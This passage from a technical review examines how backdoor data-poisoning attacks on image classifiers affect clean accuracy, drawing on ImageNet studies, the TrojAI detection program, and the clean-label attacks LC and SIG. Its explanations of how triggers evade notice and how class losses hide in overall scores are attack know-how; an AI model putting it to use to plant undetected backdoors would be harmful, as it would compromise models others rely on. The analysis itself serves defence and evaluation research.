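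Schneider and colleagues ended each run when accuracy stopped improving or the network began to overfit, so the networks may not all have trained for the same time, which complicates the comparison a little. Early stopping also affects whether the network learns the backdoor at all. The network learns the random patch grids only after about 70 passes through the training data, once it has begun to overfit, and the attack then goes from almost never working to almost always working.

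They also attacked larger sets with 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 classes, the last of which has 7.8 million images. They report attack success for these sets but not clean accuracy.

### A less visible attack from 2026

Lin and colleagues start from the same bit strings but replace the visible grids with faint noise. A small network generates the noise for all 1,000 classes together. It learns to fool a clean ResNet-18 while keeping the change to each image below a set limit. With two altered images per class, the attack succeeds 72.0% of the time, compared with 0.4% for the blended version of the 2023 attack.

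The clean ResNet-18 scored 69.71%. At poisoning ratios of 0.16%, 0.39% and 0.62%, the backdoored networks averaged 69.72%, 69.66% and 69.70%, so the largest drop in the average is 0.05 points. Each average covers networks with different limits on how visible the noise could be, so the spread reported beside it, from 0.07 to 0.30 points, combines the effect of that limit with ordinary variation between runs.

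Individual results vary more than the averages. In Lin and colleagues' tests of other design choices at a 0.62% ratio, clean accuracy ranged from 69.04% to 69.9%. One network scored 69.14%, 0.57 points below the clean network, but its attack success rate was only 0.08%, so it had no backdoor. A half-point drop in a single run is therefore weak evidence here that a backdoor lowers accuracy. None of these networks fell a full point below the clean network.

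It is less certain that the baseline is matched. Lin and colleagues describe one training recipe for their ImageNet classifiers but don't explicitly say that they used it for the clean network. The 69.71% could instead be the accuracy of the clean ResNet-18 they downloaded to design the triggers.

For two other architectures, they give no accuracy for a model without a backdoor. Their backdoored ResNet-50 networks reach between 74.60% and 75.17%. The drop would be 1.7 to 2.2 points from the 76.83% that the SAMix paper reports for a plain ResNet-50 after 100 passes, but only 0.1 to 0.7 points from the 75.3% on the leaderboard for the original ResNet-50 of 2015. For the vision transformer, the model attacked at the lowest ratio can serve as a rough baseline, because the attack succeeded only 5.1% of the time. Its clean accuracy was 61.62%. At the highest ratio, the attack succeeded 75.4% of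 the time and clean accuracy was 61.15%, or 0.47 points lower.

### Two hundred classes and pretrained weights

Subsets of ImageNet take less compute and allow higher poisoning ratios. For their 2020 tests of SSBA, Li and colleagues randomly picked 200 classes with 500 training images each and altered 10% of the total. The target label therefore had 10,000 altered images and only 500 genuine ones, an imbalance that Wu and colleagues avoided on the full dataset.

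The three attacks did little harm to overall accuracy. SSBA lowered it by less than half a point on both ResNet-18 and VGG-16. The blended attack lowered it by 0.7 points on ResNet-18 but raised it by 0.4 on VGG-16, and BadNets raised it by 0.7 on VGG-16. With 10,000 test images, any difference smaller than about one point could be sampling error, if we cautiously assume that the clean and backdoored models make unrelated mistakes. The differences for all three attacks on both networks were smaller than that.

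Changing the target class made less difference here than it did on faces. With three other target classes, SSBA's drop was between 0.2 and 0.4 points. The drop was 0.7 points when Li and colleagues hid the string with an encoder trained on faces.

The networks in these tests were probably not trained from scratch. The clean ResNet-18 scored 85.8% after at most 30 passes through the training data at a low learning rate. On Tiny ImageNet, which also has 200 classes with 500 training images each, OpenMixup's plain ResNet-18 reached only 61.68% after 400 passes. Tiny ImageNet's images are much smaller, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. Li and colleagues don't mention pretrained weights when describing their training, but pretraining on the full ImageNet would easily explain the score.

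If so, the comparison is still fair as long as the clean network started the same way. But it only measures the accuracy lost when a backdoor is added while adapting a network that already recognises these classes. Such a network has already been trained on clean versions of the pictures that the attacker altered, so poisoning should reduce its accuracy less than that of a network trained from scratch. Schneider and colleagues trained their networks from scratch, but altered at most 0.62% of ImageNet. Neither study shows how much accuracy a network trained from scratch on large pictures would lose at a 10% poisoning ratio.

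### Matched and unmatched comparisons

The table leaves out the universal attacks that failed to produce a working backdoor. Accuracies, ratios and success rates are in percent, and drops are in percentage points. A negative drop is a gain.

| Attack | Classes | Network | Poisoning ratio | Clean baseline | Backdoored accuracy | Drop | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Clean network from the same study** | | | | | | | |
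| Universal patch, shared features | 1,000 | ResNet-18 | 0.16–0.62 | 68.49 | 68.91–68.94 | −0.45 to −0.42 | 80.1–95.7 |
| Universal patch, random grid | 1,000 | ResNet-18 | 0.62 | 68.49 | 69.43 | −0.94 | 100 |
| Universal blended, shared features | 1,000 | ResNet-18 | 0.39–0.62 | 68.49 | 68.77–69.78 | −1.29 to −0.28 | 74.9–92.9 |
| BadNets | 200 | ResNet-18 | 10 | 85.8 | 85.9 | −0.1 | 99.7 |
| Blended | 200 | ResNet-18 | 10 | 85.8 | 85.1 | 0.7 | 95.8 |
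| SSBA | 200 | ResNet-18 | 10 | 85.8 | 85.5 | 0.3 | 99.5 |
| BadNets | 200 | VGG-16 | 10 | 83.9 | 84.6 | −0.7 | 100 |
| Blended | 200 | VGG-16 | 10 | 83.9 | 84.3 | −0.4 | 96.9 |
| SSBA | 200 | VGG-16 | 10 | 83.9 | 83.5 | 0.4 | 98.6 |
| **Probably matched** | | | | | | | |
| Universal faint noise (averages) | 1,000 | ResNet-18 | 0.16–0.62 | 69.71 | 69.66–69.72 | −0.01 to 0.05 | 72.0–93.8 |
| **Unmatched or missing baseline** | | | | | | | |
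| BadNets | 1,000 | PreAct-ResNet18 | 0.1 | 72.33, leaderboard | 69.21 | 3.12, unreliable | 75.86 |
| Blended | 1,000 | PreAct-ResNet18 | 0.1 | 72.33, leaderboard | 69.24 | 3.09, unreliable | 98.59 |
| Universal faint noise | 1,000 | ResNet-50 | 0.16–0.62 | missing | 74.60–75.17 | unknown | 79.4–93.8 |
| Universal faint noise | 1,000 | Vision transformer | 0.16–0.62 | missing | 61.15–61.62 | unknown | 5.1–75.4 |

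## What the TrojAI models can and cannot show

The ImageNet figures come from a few dozen networks, whereas TrojAI, a US government research program, trained thousands of image classifiers and put backdoors in about half of them. Its test team describes every model in the first three public training sets as more than 99% accurate, with or without a backdoor. But the program held back models that missed its accuracy standard, so we can't use the released collection to measure how much a backdoor usually lowers accuracy, or as strong support for the one-point claim.

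The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, announced TrojAI in 2019 and began it in 2020. IARPA wanted software that could tell whether a finished model had a hidden backdoor, because many organizations get their models from outside and never see the training data. The program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes how TrojAI grew from image classifiers to language models, malware classifiers and agents that act in simulated worlds.

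The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests and led the construction of the models. *Trojan Detection Evaluation* (Majurski, Juba and colleagues, 2020) lists IARPA and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory as its partners. In a typical round, NIST published one set of models with the answers and withheld two more. Research teams submitted detectors, and NIST ran them against hidden models on isolated machines and posted the scores on a public leaderboard.

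### Invented signs on real roads

Each training picture starts as a photograph of a road, often from the Cityscapes collection of street scenes. The program's software pastes an invented traffic sign onto it and varies the result with rain, fog, noise, rotation and changes of viewing angle.

The triggers are either polygons or filters. A polygon trigger is a single-colour patch with 3 to 12 sides, stuck on the sign much like the Post-it note in *BadNets*. A filter trigger changes the colours of the whole picture, for example by giving it a sepia tint. For both, the team plants the backdoor by poisoning the training data and changing the labels.

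Many of the triggers work only on one class, and some work only in one position or one colour. To teach the network these limits, the team also put triggers on the wrong class or in the wrong place and kept the correct labels. WaNet's noise mode has a similar purpose.

Parts of the TrojAI setup would suit a study of clean accuracy very well. A computer generates the images, so the team can make as many clean ones as it likes, and poisoned images needn't replace any of them. In the early rounds, the team also trained each network from scratch with its own random seed. But the task is easy, since a network only has to tell five drawn signs apart. It probably has plenty of capacity left for a trigger, so high clean accuracy here is weak evidence about CIFAR-100 or ImageNet.

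### Round 1

The first round dates from June 2020. According to NIST's *image-classification-jun2020*, the round's training set contains 1,000 models of three convolutional architectures (ResNet50, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121). Each model sorts pictures into five classes of sign, chosen from 600. The two hidden sets contain another 200 models in total.

NIST poisoned half of the models with polygon triggers and varied two things besides the architecture:

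- The polygon covers about 6% or about 20% of the sign, give or take four percentage points.
- About 10% or about 50% of the images in the target class carry the trigger, give or take five.

The second figure is a share of one class, not the poisoning ratio. If the five classes are equally large, the two settings poison about 2% and 10% of all training images, and the heavier setting matches the highest ratio in BackdoorBench.

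NIST calls all 1,000 models "human level", which it defines as classification accuracy above 99%. It chose the architecture, trigger size and poisoned share to learn what makes a backdoor hard to detect, and none of the three mattered much. NIST did not design the round to measure lost accuracy.

Because of a software bug, a few models labeled as poisoned contain no trigger. NIST's dataset page lists four such models in the training set and two in the test set, while a NIST notice to participants gives four in total, two in each set. These models are best left out of any comparison between clean and poisoned models, because they have no backdoor. They also passed the release checks, so either those checks didn't cover attack success in Round 1 or the same bug stopped them from working.

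### Accuracy criteria in the later rounds

The counts in this table include the hidden sets, and the accuracy is the one NIST gives when it describes the models.

| Round | Models released | Main change | Stated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, June 2020 | 1,200 | polygon triggers, 5 classes | above 99% |
| 2, August 2020 | 1,392 | filter triggers, 5 to 25 classes | above 99% |
| 3, December 2020 | 1,584 | adversarial training | above 99% |
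| 4, February 2021 | 1,583 | up to two triggers in a model | "human level", no figure |
| 11, September 2022 | 720 | up to four triggers, up to about 130 classes | no figure |

The second round is much more varied than the first. NIST's *image-classification-aug2020* lists more than 20 architectures, from small networks designed for phones to ResNet-152. The backdoor affects one class, two classes or all of them, and between 1% and 50% of the target-class images carry the trigger.

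Round 3 keeps that design and adds adversarial training. During training, the software changes some pictures very slightly, in whatever way is most likely to cause a mistake, and trains the network to label them correctly anyway. According to NIST's *image-classification-dec2020*, the software makes these changes in 10% or 30% of the batches and may shift each pixel by up to 4, 8 or 16 of its 255 brightness levels. NIST describes the Round 3 models as more than 99% accurate. That standard was probably harder to meet than in the first two rounds, because adversarial training often lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures.

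The Round 4 entry in NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* describes 1,008 adversarially trained "human level" models (Reese and colleagues count 1,007) but gives no accuracy figure. NIST used that phrase for accuracy above 99% in the three earlier rounds, so it presumably applied the same standard.

NIST's *image-classification-sep2022* gives no accuracy figure for Round 11. However, NIST also put stray triggers into the clean models' training pictures and kept the correct labels, which would make a comparison fairer. The clean and backdoored models therefore differ less in the kinds of picture they learned from and more in whether a trigger changes the answer.

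### Why NIST wanted accurate models

A network that keeps getting one kind of picture wrong may have a backdoor, or it may just be badly trained. Reese and colleagues warn that the error rate and overall accuracy are "significant confounders in trojan detection". The research teams had false alarms throughout the program, and many turned out to be ordinary misclassification. If the backdoored models had been noticeably less accurate than the clean ones, a detector could have done well by measuring accuracy, without finding any triggers. The test team therefore tried to make every model as accurate as it could.

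Accuracy still affected detection. In Round 4, the best detectors had more trouble with backdoored models that scored lower on triggered images, perhaps because those backdoors were weaker. In Round 11, they had more trouble with models that scored higher on both clean and triggered images.

The clearest sign that detectors may sometimes mistake a poor model for a backdoored one comes from a 2024 round on malware classifiers. Detectors recognised 89% of the backdoored models whose clean accuracy was below about 86.5%, and 82% of the more accurate ones. They correctly cleared 26% of the less accurate clean models and 33% of those that scored at least 89.2%. Both differences are in the direction this mistake would produce, although the margins of error overlap slightly.

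Choosing accurate models makes sense for a detection contest, but it excludes the less accurate models that would be most useful for measuring how much a backdoor lowers clean accuracy.

### What the selection hides

If every model scores between 99% and 100%, the average for the backdoored models must be within one point of the average for the clean ones, whatever the backdoors did. The first three rounds therefore could not have contradicted the one-point claim.

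Selection also shrinks differences smaller than a point. Suppose clean networks average 99.2% and backdoored ones 98.7%, and accuracy in each group follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. These numbers are invented, but they show how the effect works:

| | Clean networks | Backdoored networks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all networks trained | 99.20% | 98.70% | 0.50 points |
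| Share scoring above 99% | 75% | 16% | |
| Average of those above 99% | 99.33% | 99.16% | 0.17 points |

Two thirds of the drop has disappeared. Most of the evidence for the drop is now in the second row, which shows how many networks of each kind failed. A collection of only successful models doesn't include that information.

The released models do establish the more limited claim that a network can have both a working backdoor and very high clean accuracy. This is not a rare accident. The public training sets of the first three rounds contain about 1,550 backdoored models, with polygon and filter triggers, light and heavy poisoning, and more than 20 architectures. An attacker can also train several models and keep the good ones, as NIST did. The collection is therefore strong evidence that a high test score doesn't rule out a backdoor.

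The 1,550 TrojAI models are much weaker evidence about how much clean accuracy classifiers typically lose to backdoor attacks, because we don't know how many attempts it took to get them or how accurate the failed attempts were.

### Pass rates in the 2020 software paper

One early experiment does report how many models failed. Karra, Ashcraft and Fendley (2020), in *The TrojAI Software Framework*, describe the program's open-source tools for making triggered datasets and training networks on them. After training a classifier, the software tests it on three sets of images:

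- **Clean test data** contains every test image without a trigger, and gives the usual clean accuracy.
- **Triggered test data** contains the images with the trigger added, and gives the attack success rate.
- **Clean test data of triggered labels** contains untriggered images from only those classes that the attacker altered in training.

The third set can reveal per-class damage that is mostly hidden in the overall score. Karra and colleagues trained networks on MNIST to classify a triggered 4 as a 5, so the third set contained only 4s without the trigger.

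They trained 2,160 networks in all, 15 for each of 144 combinations of settings. The trigger was either an upside-down lambda or a random black-and-white pattern, and it sat in a fixed place or moved from picture to picture. They also varied its rotation, the batch size and the poisoning level, which ran from 5% to 50%. (That is presumably a share of the 4s, since there aren't enough 4s to make up half of the dataset.)

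A network passed if it reached 95% on both clean and triggered images. This table adds up the passes for three of the triggers, all without rotation. Each total is out of 45 networks, 15 at each of three batch sizes.

| Trigger | 5% poisoned | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lambda, fixed place | 45 | 45 | 45 | 44 | 38 | 43 |
| Lambda, moving | 41 | 36 | 26 | 17 | 8 | 6 |
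| Random pattern, moving | 45 | 44 | 41 | 32 | 28 | 29 |

When the lambda trigger stays in a fixed place, nearly every network passes even at the highest poisoning level. When the trigger moves, only 6 of 45 pass. Those six keep at least 95% clean accuracy, so someone who saw only them would conclude that heavily poisoned networks with a moving trigger do so in general.

The pass rates don't show how much clean accuracy fell. A network could fail because its backdoor was weak, because it had lost clean accuracy, or both, and Karra and colleagues' counts combine these cases. A moving trigger is probably harder to learn. If the network can't reliably detect it, half of the 4s in training look like ordinary 4s with the wrong label, which could lower both clean accuracy and the backdoor's success rate.

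There is no clean baseline either, because the lowest poisoning level was 5%. Karra and colleagues found that neither the position nor the rotation of the trigger affected how many passes through the data a network needed before its loss on clean images stopped improving. They take this to mean that networks learn the clean task at the same speed whatever the trigger. But they averaged only over networks that had passed screening, so the finding has the same selection problem as the released TrojAI models.

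### Comparing the groups with the published metadata

NIST makes it fairly easy to compare the released models. In Round 2, for example, each model comes with a file of final training statistics and another with results for every pass through the data, and one spreadsheet describes all the models. A researcher could use these files to calculate the average clean accuracy of each group without running the models.

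The statistics files are a better source for this than the accuracy files for each model's example pictures. In Rounds 2 and 3, NIST supplies only 10 to 20 example pictures per class. A five-class model may have just 50, so one mistake changes its score by two percentage points.

There seems to be no published comparison of clean accuracy between models with and without a backdoor in the image rounds. One chapter of the final report, on how fully networks use their capacity, assumes that the two groups are equally accurate and treats any difference in the challenge models as negligible. That assumption is safe given NIST's selection of the models, but the chapter doesn't test it.

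The leaderboards for removing backdoors come closer to a direct comparison, because they list average clean accuracy separately for clean and backdoored models. But those averages are measured after a team has tried to repair the models, and Reese and colleagues expect any repair to reduce clean accuracy somewhat. A submission that returned every model unchanged would give the comparison directly, but it would not be very precise, because the June 2024 image round has only 24 test models.

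The larger rounds would give a precise estimate of the difference in accuracy. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.3 points across models, 500 models in each group would give the difference a standard error of about 0.02 points, which is far more precise than any comparison of single runs in BackdoorBench. But selection had already reduced the difference being estimated.

### What the leftovers could add

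NIST has also published many of the models it held back. Reese and colleagues count 19,264 released models across all types of task, 6,790 of them in the image-classification rounds, and 28,235 leftovers. Only two of the image-classification rounds appear in the list of leftovers:

| Round | Released | Leftover | Leftover share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, December 2020 | 1,584 | 867 | 35% |
| 4, February 2021 | 1,583 | 1,835 | 54% |

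The last column is not a failure rate, because it covers models left out for different reasons. According to the entry for these models in NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*, some were extras, while others missed the criteria for accuracy or attack success or were left out for other reasons. The entry doesn't give a number for each group.

About 792 of the released Round 3 models have backdoors. The share of backdoored models that failed the accuracy test could be anywhere from zero, if all 867 leftovers were extras, to 52%, if all 867 were backdoored models with low clean accuracy. For Round 4, the same calculation gives a range from zero to about 70%. The true shares are presumably well inside these ranges, but we can't narrow them from the totals.

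The metadata might show whether backdoors lower clean accuracy. A researcher could pool the released and leftover models from one round, look up the clean accuracy of each, and compare backdoored with clean models that have the same architecture and adversarial-training settings, which also affect accuracy. The share of each group below 99% would be as informative as the averages, because those are the models the release rule removed.

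Backdoored models whose triggers failed should go into a separate group, where they could serve as an extra baseline, like the failed runs in BackdoorBench.

Even the pooled models would not be a random sample of everything the team trained. NIST warns that the extra models may be poorly trained and unfit for their purpose, and the team may not have kept every failure. Reese and colleagues describe the extras as coming from the bulk injection of trojans, so backdoored models may well outnumber clean ones among them. That imbalance alone wouldn't bias a comparison of averages. But if the team had kept its failed backdoored models and thrown away its failed clean ones, backdoors would appear to reduce accuracy more than they did.

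## When poisoning uses up the target class

Nearly all the drops in clean accuracy given so far are averages over a whole test set, and an average can stay high even when a network fails completely on one class. LC and SIG, BackdoorBench's two clean-label attacks, probably caused this failure when they altered every training image of the target class, which left no ordinary images of it to train on. Clean accuracy fell by more than nine points on CIFAR-10, but the same failure could lower it by less than one point on a dataset with more classes.

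### How LC and SIG work

A network has little reason to learn a trigger that appears on correctly labelled pictures, because it can recognise a bird by its shape and ignore the pattern in the corner. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) confirmed this on CIFAR-10 by restricting BadNets to pictures of the target class. Even with the trigger on a quarter of that class, the attack succeeded more than half the time for only one of the ten possible targets.

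LC therefore makes the pictures harder to recognise before adding the trigger. The attacker alters each one slightly, in the way that most increases the error of a separate network trained earlier, so the trigger becomes the easiest clue to the correct label. Turner and colleagues found that the loss on these pictures without the trigger stayed high throughout training, so the network being trained on them was relying on the trigger.

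Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, introduced SIG, which leaves the picture recognisable and adds a regular pattern to many more images. On road signs, the pattern is a wave of faint vertical stripes:

change in brightness at column j = Δ × sin(2π × j × f ÷ m)

Here m is the number of columns in the image, f is the number of waves across it, and Δ is their strength. On handwritten digits, the trigger is a ramp that gradually brightens the image from left to right.

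These are the clean accuracies in the two 2019 papers:

| Attack and dataset | Share of target class altered | Clean baseline | Backdoored accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LC, CIFAR-10, with augmentation | 0.4–25% | not given separately | 92% |
| LC, CIFAR-10, without augmentation | 0.4–25% | not given separately | 87% |
| SIG (ramp), MNIST | up to 40% | 99% | above 97% |
| SIG (wave), 16 classes of GTSRB | 20% | about 98% | above 95% in every class |

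Neither paper shows that the drop in clean accuracy is below one point. Turner and colleagues write that LC had no apparent effect on accuracy, but they round to whole percentages. Barni and colleagues give lower limits on accuracy, so the drop on MNIST could be nearly two points. Their road-sign backdoor was also fairly weak. Even on the seven classes where it worked best, it succeeded between 26% and 93% of the time, depending on the target and the strength of the wave.

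Both papers warn against altering too much of the target class. Barni and colleagues want the trigger to be sufficient, but not necessary, for the network to choose the target class. When Turner and colleagues altered all 5,000 training images of the target class, the network came to depend entirely on the trigger and misclassified the whole class when the trigger was absent.

### The collapse at 10%

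BackdoorBench recreates that last experiment at its highest poisoning ratio, 10%. On CIFAR-10, that is 5,000 training images, the number in one class. The table shows Wu and colleagues' 2022 results for PreAct-ResNet18, whose clean accuracy is 93.90%.

| Poisoning ratio | Share of target class altered | LC, clean accuracy (attack success) | SIG, clean accuracy (attack success) |
|---|---|---|---|
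| 0.5% | 5% | 93.66% (18.6%) | 93.80% (82.4%) |
| 1% | 10% | 93.78% (90.6%) | 93.82% (83.4%) |
| 5% | 50% | 93.29% (99.5%) | 93.64% (97.1%) |
| 10% | 100% | 84.59% (99.9%) | 84.48% (98.3%) |

Poisoning all of the target class instead of half lowers clean accuracy by about nine points and raises attack success by at most 1.2 points, so an attacker would have no reason to do it. The nine-point drops come from a setting that the inventors of both attacks had advised against, so they are a poor guide to how much clean-label attacks usually reduce accuracy.

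Later models support the result at 5%. In *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, Song, Song and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with half of the target class altered. Clean accuracy was 94.72% with LC and 94.69% with SIG, and both attacks succeeded at least 98% of the time.

The size of the collapse doesn't depend on how well the backdoor works. In a 2022 sensitivity test, Wu and colleagues varied the frequency of SIG's wave. The attack succeeded 48.3% of the time at the lowest frequency and 97.2% at the highest, but clean accuracy stayed between 84.47% and 84.75% throughout. These accuracies are consistent with a poisoning ratio of 10%.

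### The most that one class can cost

Overall accuracy is an average of the accuracies on each class, weighted by the number of test images. The drop is therefore a weighted average too:

drop = sum over all classes of (class's share of the test set × points lost on that class)

If only the target class changes, every other term is zero:

drop = target class's share × points lost on the target class

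Losing all accuracy on one class lowers overall accuracy by at most that class's share of the test set, which is ten points on CIFAR-10. If the clean network is about as accurate on the target class as on the others, the expected drop is a tenth of its overall accuracy. The table compares that prediction with the 2022 drops at a 10% poisoning ratio, all in percentage points.

| Network | Predicted drop | LC | SIG |
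|---|---|---|---|
| PreAct-ResNet18 | 9.39 | 9.31 | 9.42 |
| VGG-19 | 9.14 | 9.17 | 9.69 |
| DenseNet-161 | 8.68 | 8.14 | 8.19 |
| MobileNetV3-Large | 8.44 | 8.91 | 7.31 |
| ViT-B/16 | 9.66 | 9.69 | 9.55 |

Nine of the ten drops are within 0.6 points of the prediction, so the loss of one class explains nearly all of the collapse.

The bound covers only the accuracy lost on the target class. Other classes can lose accuracy too, which would make the drop larger. They can also gain a little, because a network that never predicts "airplane" without a trigger can't misclassify a clean image of a bird as an airplane.

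The small drops at a 5% ratio could also be concentrated in the target class, which would lower accuracy on that class by 6.1 points with LC and 2.6 points with SIG.

### Restoring the class with a little clean data

Wu and colleagues' fine-tuning test gives the network the clean target-class images it lacked during training. The 2,500 clean CIFAR-10 images should include about 250 from that class. In the 2022 results for PreAct-ResNet18, fine-tuning on all 2,500 raised clean accuracy from 84.59% to 90.83% for LC and from 84.48% to 90.80% for SIG. If accuracy on the other nine classes stayed the same, accuracy on the target class rose from about zero to 63%. It may have risen further, because fine-tuning usually lowers accuracy on the other classes slightly.

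Fine-tuning also removed most of the backdoor. Attack success fell to 11.3% for LC and 2.4% for SIG, whereas at a 5% poisoning ratio both attacks still succeeded more than 96% of the time after fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues examined this difference for LC in 2024. Before fine-tuning, the network poisoned at 5% already classified 99% of the clean fine-tuning images correctly, so fine-tuning had few errors to correct and barely changed the weights. The network poisoned at 10% classified 92% correctly. They attribute this lower score to a generally poorer fit to clean images, but a network that classified nine classes perfectly and always got the tenth wrong would score about 90%, so most of the errors were probably in the target class.

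A network can recover the lost class and keep the backdoor. When Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the VGG-19 model poisoned with SIG at 10%, clean accuracy rose from 81.69% to 86.89% and the attack still succeeded 98.2% of the time, so the backdoor did not depend on the earlier loss.

### Losing a road sign and passing the test

The collapse is easy to see on CIFAR-10 because each class makes up a tenth of the test set. GTSRB has 43 classes of unequal size, and BackdoorBench's target, class 0 (20 km/h speed limit signs), is one of the smallest.

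The target class, class 0, has 60 test images, a figure that can be worked out from two sets of results. In the 2022 benchmark, some failed defences left networks that gave the target label to every picture, with an attack success rate of 100% and a clean accuracy of 0.48%. Such a network is right only on pictures from the target class, so that class must make up about 0.48% of the 12,630 test images, which is 60 or 61. In Song and colleagues' 2026 results, the losses on this class, averaged over three repairs, are multiples of 0.56 points, or one image in 180, so each test used 60 images.

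A network that misread all 60 of the 20 km/h signs in the test set would lose at most 0.48 points of overall accuracy. PreAct-ResNet18's accuracy would fall from 98.46% to about 98.0%, well within a one-point limit. The network could also misread every sign in a second class of the same size and stay within that limit, with a total drop of 0.95 points.

This example is a calculation, not a published experiment. Wu and colleagues note that a clean-label attack can't alter more images than the target class contains, so the higher ratios may not apply to datasets with small classes. But a lower ratio is also enough to use up a small class. If class 0 makes up about half a percent of the training set, a poisoning ratio of about half a percent would use it up.

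Losing a class becomes harder to notice as the number of classes grows. This table uses rounded clean accuracies close to published ones and assumes every class is equally easy to classify.

| Dataset | One class's share of the test set | Clean accuracy | Cost of losing one class | Classes a network could lose within one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 94% | 9.4 points | none |
| CIFAR-100 | 1% | 71% | 0.71 points | 1 |
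| Tiny ImageNet | 0.5% | 58% | 0.29 points | 3 |
| ImageNet | 0.1% | 70% | 0.07 points | 14 |

Accuracy gains in other classes can hide even more of the loss, as they did in Gu and colleagues' 2017 road-sign results. Giving every class equal weight helps only when the classes differ in size. On GTSRB, it would expose the loss of the speed-limit sign, because each of the 43 classes would contribute 2.3 points to the average. It would make no difference on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet, whose test sets already have the same number of images in each class.

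### Class accuracy just after insertion

Few papers report per-class accuracy for a newly backdoored model. Gu and colleagues did so for their road signs, and TrojAI's software has a separate test for untriggered images of the altered classes. The 2019 SIG result of more than 95% in every class rules out a collapse at a 20% share. Without a clean model's scores for each class, it doesn't show how many points any class lost.

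*Narcissus* (2022) argues for reporting target-class accuracy with every clean-label attack, because a user who saw one class doing much worse than the rest would become suspicious, even without a clean model for comparison. The paper's own attack avoids this drop in accuracy by needing very few images. It computes a faint trigger that makes images look more typical of the target class to a network, so the trigger doesn't compete with what the images show. Each figure below is an average of three runs.

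| Dataset and target class | Images altered | Overall accuracy, clean → backdoored | Target-class accuracy, clean → backdoored | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, birds | 25 | 95.59% → 95.20% | 93.60% → 94.10% | 97.36% |
| PubFig faces, one celebrity | 3 | 93.64% → 93.28% | 96.87% → 95.62% | 99.89% |
| Tiny ImageNet, bullfrogs | 50 | 64.82% → 64.65% | 70.00% → 70.00% | 85.81% |

None of the three target classes shows clear damage. The fall on PubFig is smaller than it looks because, judging by the scores, the class has only about 32 test images, so each one counts for about three percentage points. Ordinary BadNets with 25 relabelled images also left accuracy on birds at 93.60%, and the attack succeeded 88.12% of the time.

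The paper's summary understates the change in overall accuracy for the other attacks. It gives the change on CIFAR-10 as within 0.39 points, but that figure is for the new attack. BadNets restricted to the target class lost 1.31 points overall, although its attack success rate was only 2.6%, so the backdoor is very unlikely to have caused the loss.

*Narcissus* also reports that, on CIFAR-10, attack success rises and target-class accuracy falls as the attacker alters more of the target class. This holds for both LC and the new attack. The table's results at low ratios are therefore not evidence that target classes keep their accuracy at the 5% and 10% ratios common elsewhere.

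BackdoorBench's released models could help fill this gap, since the benchmark's software can produce a confusion matrix, which counts how often a network assigns images from each true class to each predicted class.

### Hidden losses after repair

Papers on defences report class accuracy more often. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026), for instance, compares clean models with models trained on poisoned data under its defence, and finds only minor losses in some classes. Such a comparison measures the combined effect of the attack and the defence.

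In September 2026, Song and colleagues published a much larger study of repair, which means altering a trained model to remove its backdoor. In one case, they took a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 and backdoored with the input-aware attack. They repaired it three times with D3, a method that pushes the weights away from their backdoored values. Attack success fell from 86.25% to 0.05% and mean clean accuracy rose by 0.72 points, but the worst-affected class lost between 24 and 26 points in each repair.

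Song and colleagues compare each repaired model with the backdoored model they started from, so the repair caused the drop of 24 to 26 points. The result shows that average accuracy can hide large losses in individual classes, but it is not evidence that planting a backdoor causes such losses.

The study also shows that target-class accuracy alone can miss larger losses in other classes. The largest loss, 52 points, was on the target class, after a repair that pruned neurons from a BadNets model and lowered overall accuracy by only 1.91 points. But in 36 of the 48 combinations of dataset, attack and repair, the target was never the worst-affected class. On GTSRB with WaNet, the target lost nothing under any repair, while some other class lost 5 to 16 points.

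Worst-class figures need a baseline, because the worst of many noisy results always looks bad. CIFAR-100 has 100 test images per class, so two equally good networks with 65% accuracy could easily differ by 11 to 17 points on the class that fared worst. A 24-point loss is probably more than chance, but a 10-point loss may not be. Reporting the same figure for two clean networks trained with different seeds would show how much of the loss could be due to chance. Target-class accuracy is easier to interpret because the researcher knows which class to check before seeing the results.

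## When poisoned images look like clean ones

In BackdoorBench, BadNets and the blended attack each relabel 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, a 10% poisoning ratio. On PreAct-ResNet18, BadNets lowers clean accuracy by 2.58 points and the blended attack by only 0.43. This is probably because a network can fail to detect BadNets' small corner square but not the blended attack's cartoon, which covers the whole image. If the network doesn't detect the trigger, the poisoned image has the same effect on training as a clean image with the wrong label.

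### What an ideal classifier would do

Suppose the trigger is completely invisible. There are K equally large classes, and the attacker takes the altered images evenly from every class except the target. At a poisoning ratio of p, the share of each of those classes that has the wrong label is:

mislabelled share q = p × K ÷ (K − 1)

With ten classes and a 10% poisoning ratio, q is 11.1%. If the target class is "airplane", about 89% of the dogs in the training set are labelled "dog" and 11% "airplane". An ideal classifier, which always predicts the most likely label, still predicts "dog". It would predict "airplane" only if q exceeded 50%, which requires a poisoning ratio above 45%.

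Ambiguous pictures are a little more vulnerable. Let d be the chance that a blurry picture shows a dog, with an airplane as the only alternative. Poisoning multiplies the chance of a "dog" label by 1 − q, so the ideal classifier answers "dog" only when:

d > 1 ÷ (2 × (1 − q))

That threshold is 50% without poisoning and 56% at a 10% poisoning ratio. Few images fall between these two values, so an ideal classifier would lose very little accuracy.

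A real network trains until it fits nearly all the training labels, including the wrong ones. To label one dog "airplane", it has to rely on details peculiar to that photograph, and it may then mislabel test dogs that share those details. In the extreme case, a classifier that copied the label of the most similar training image would label about 11% of dogs "airplane".

### Wrong labels without a trigger

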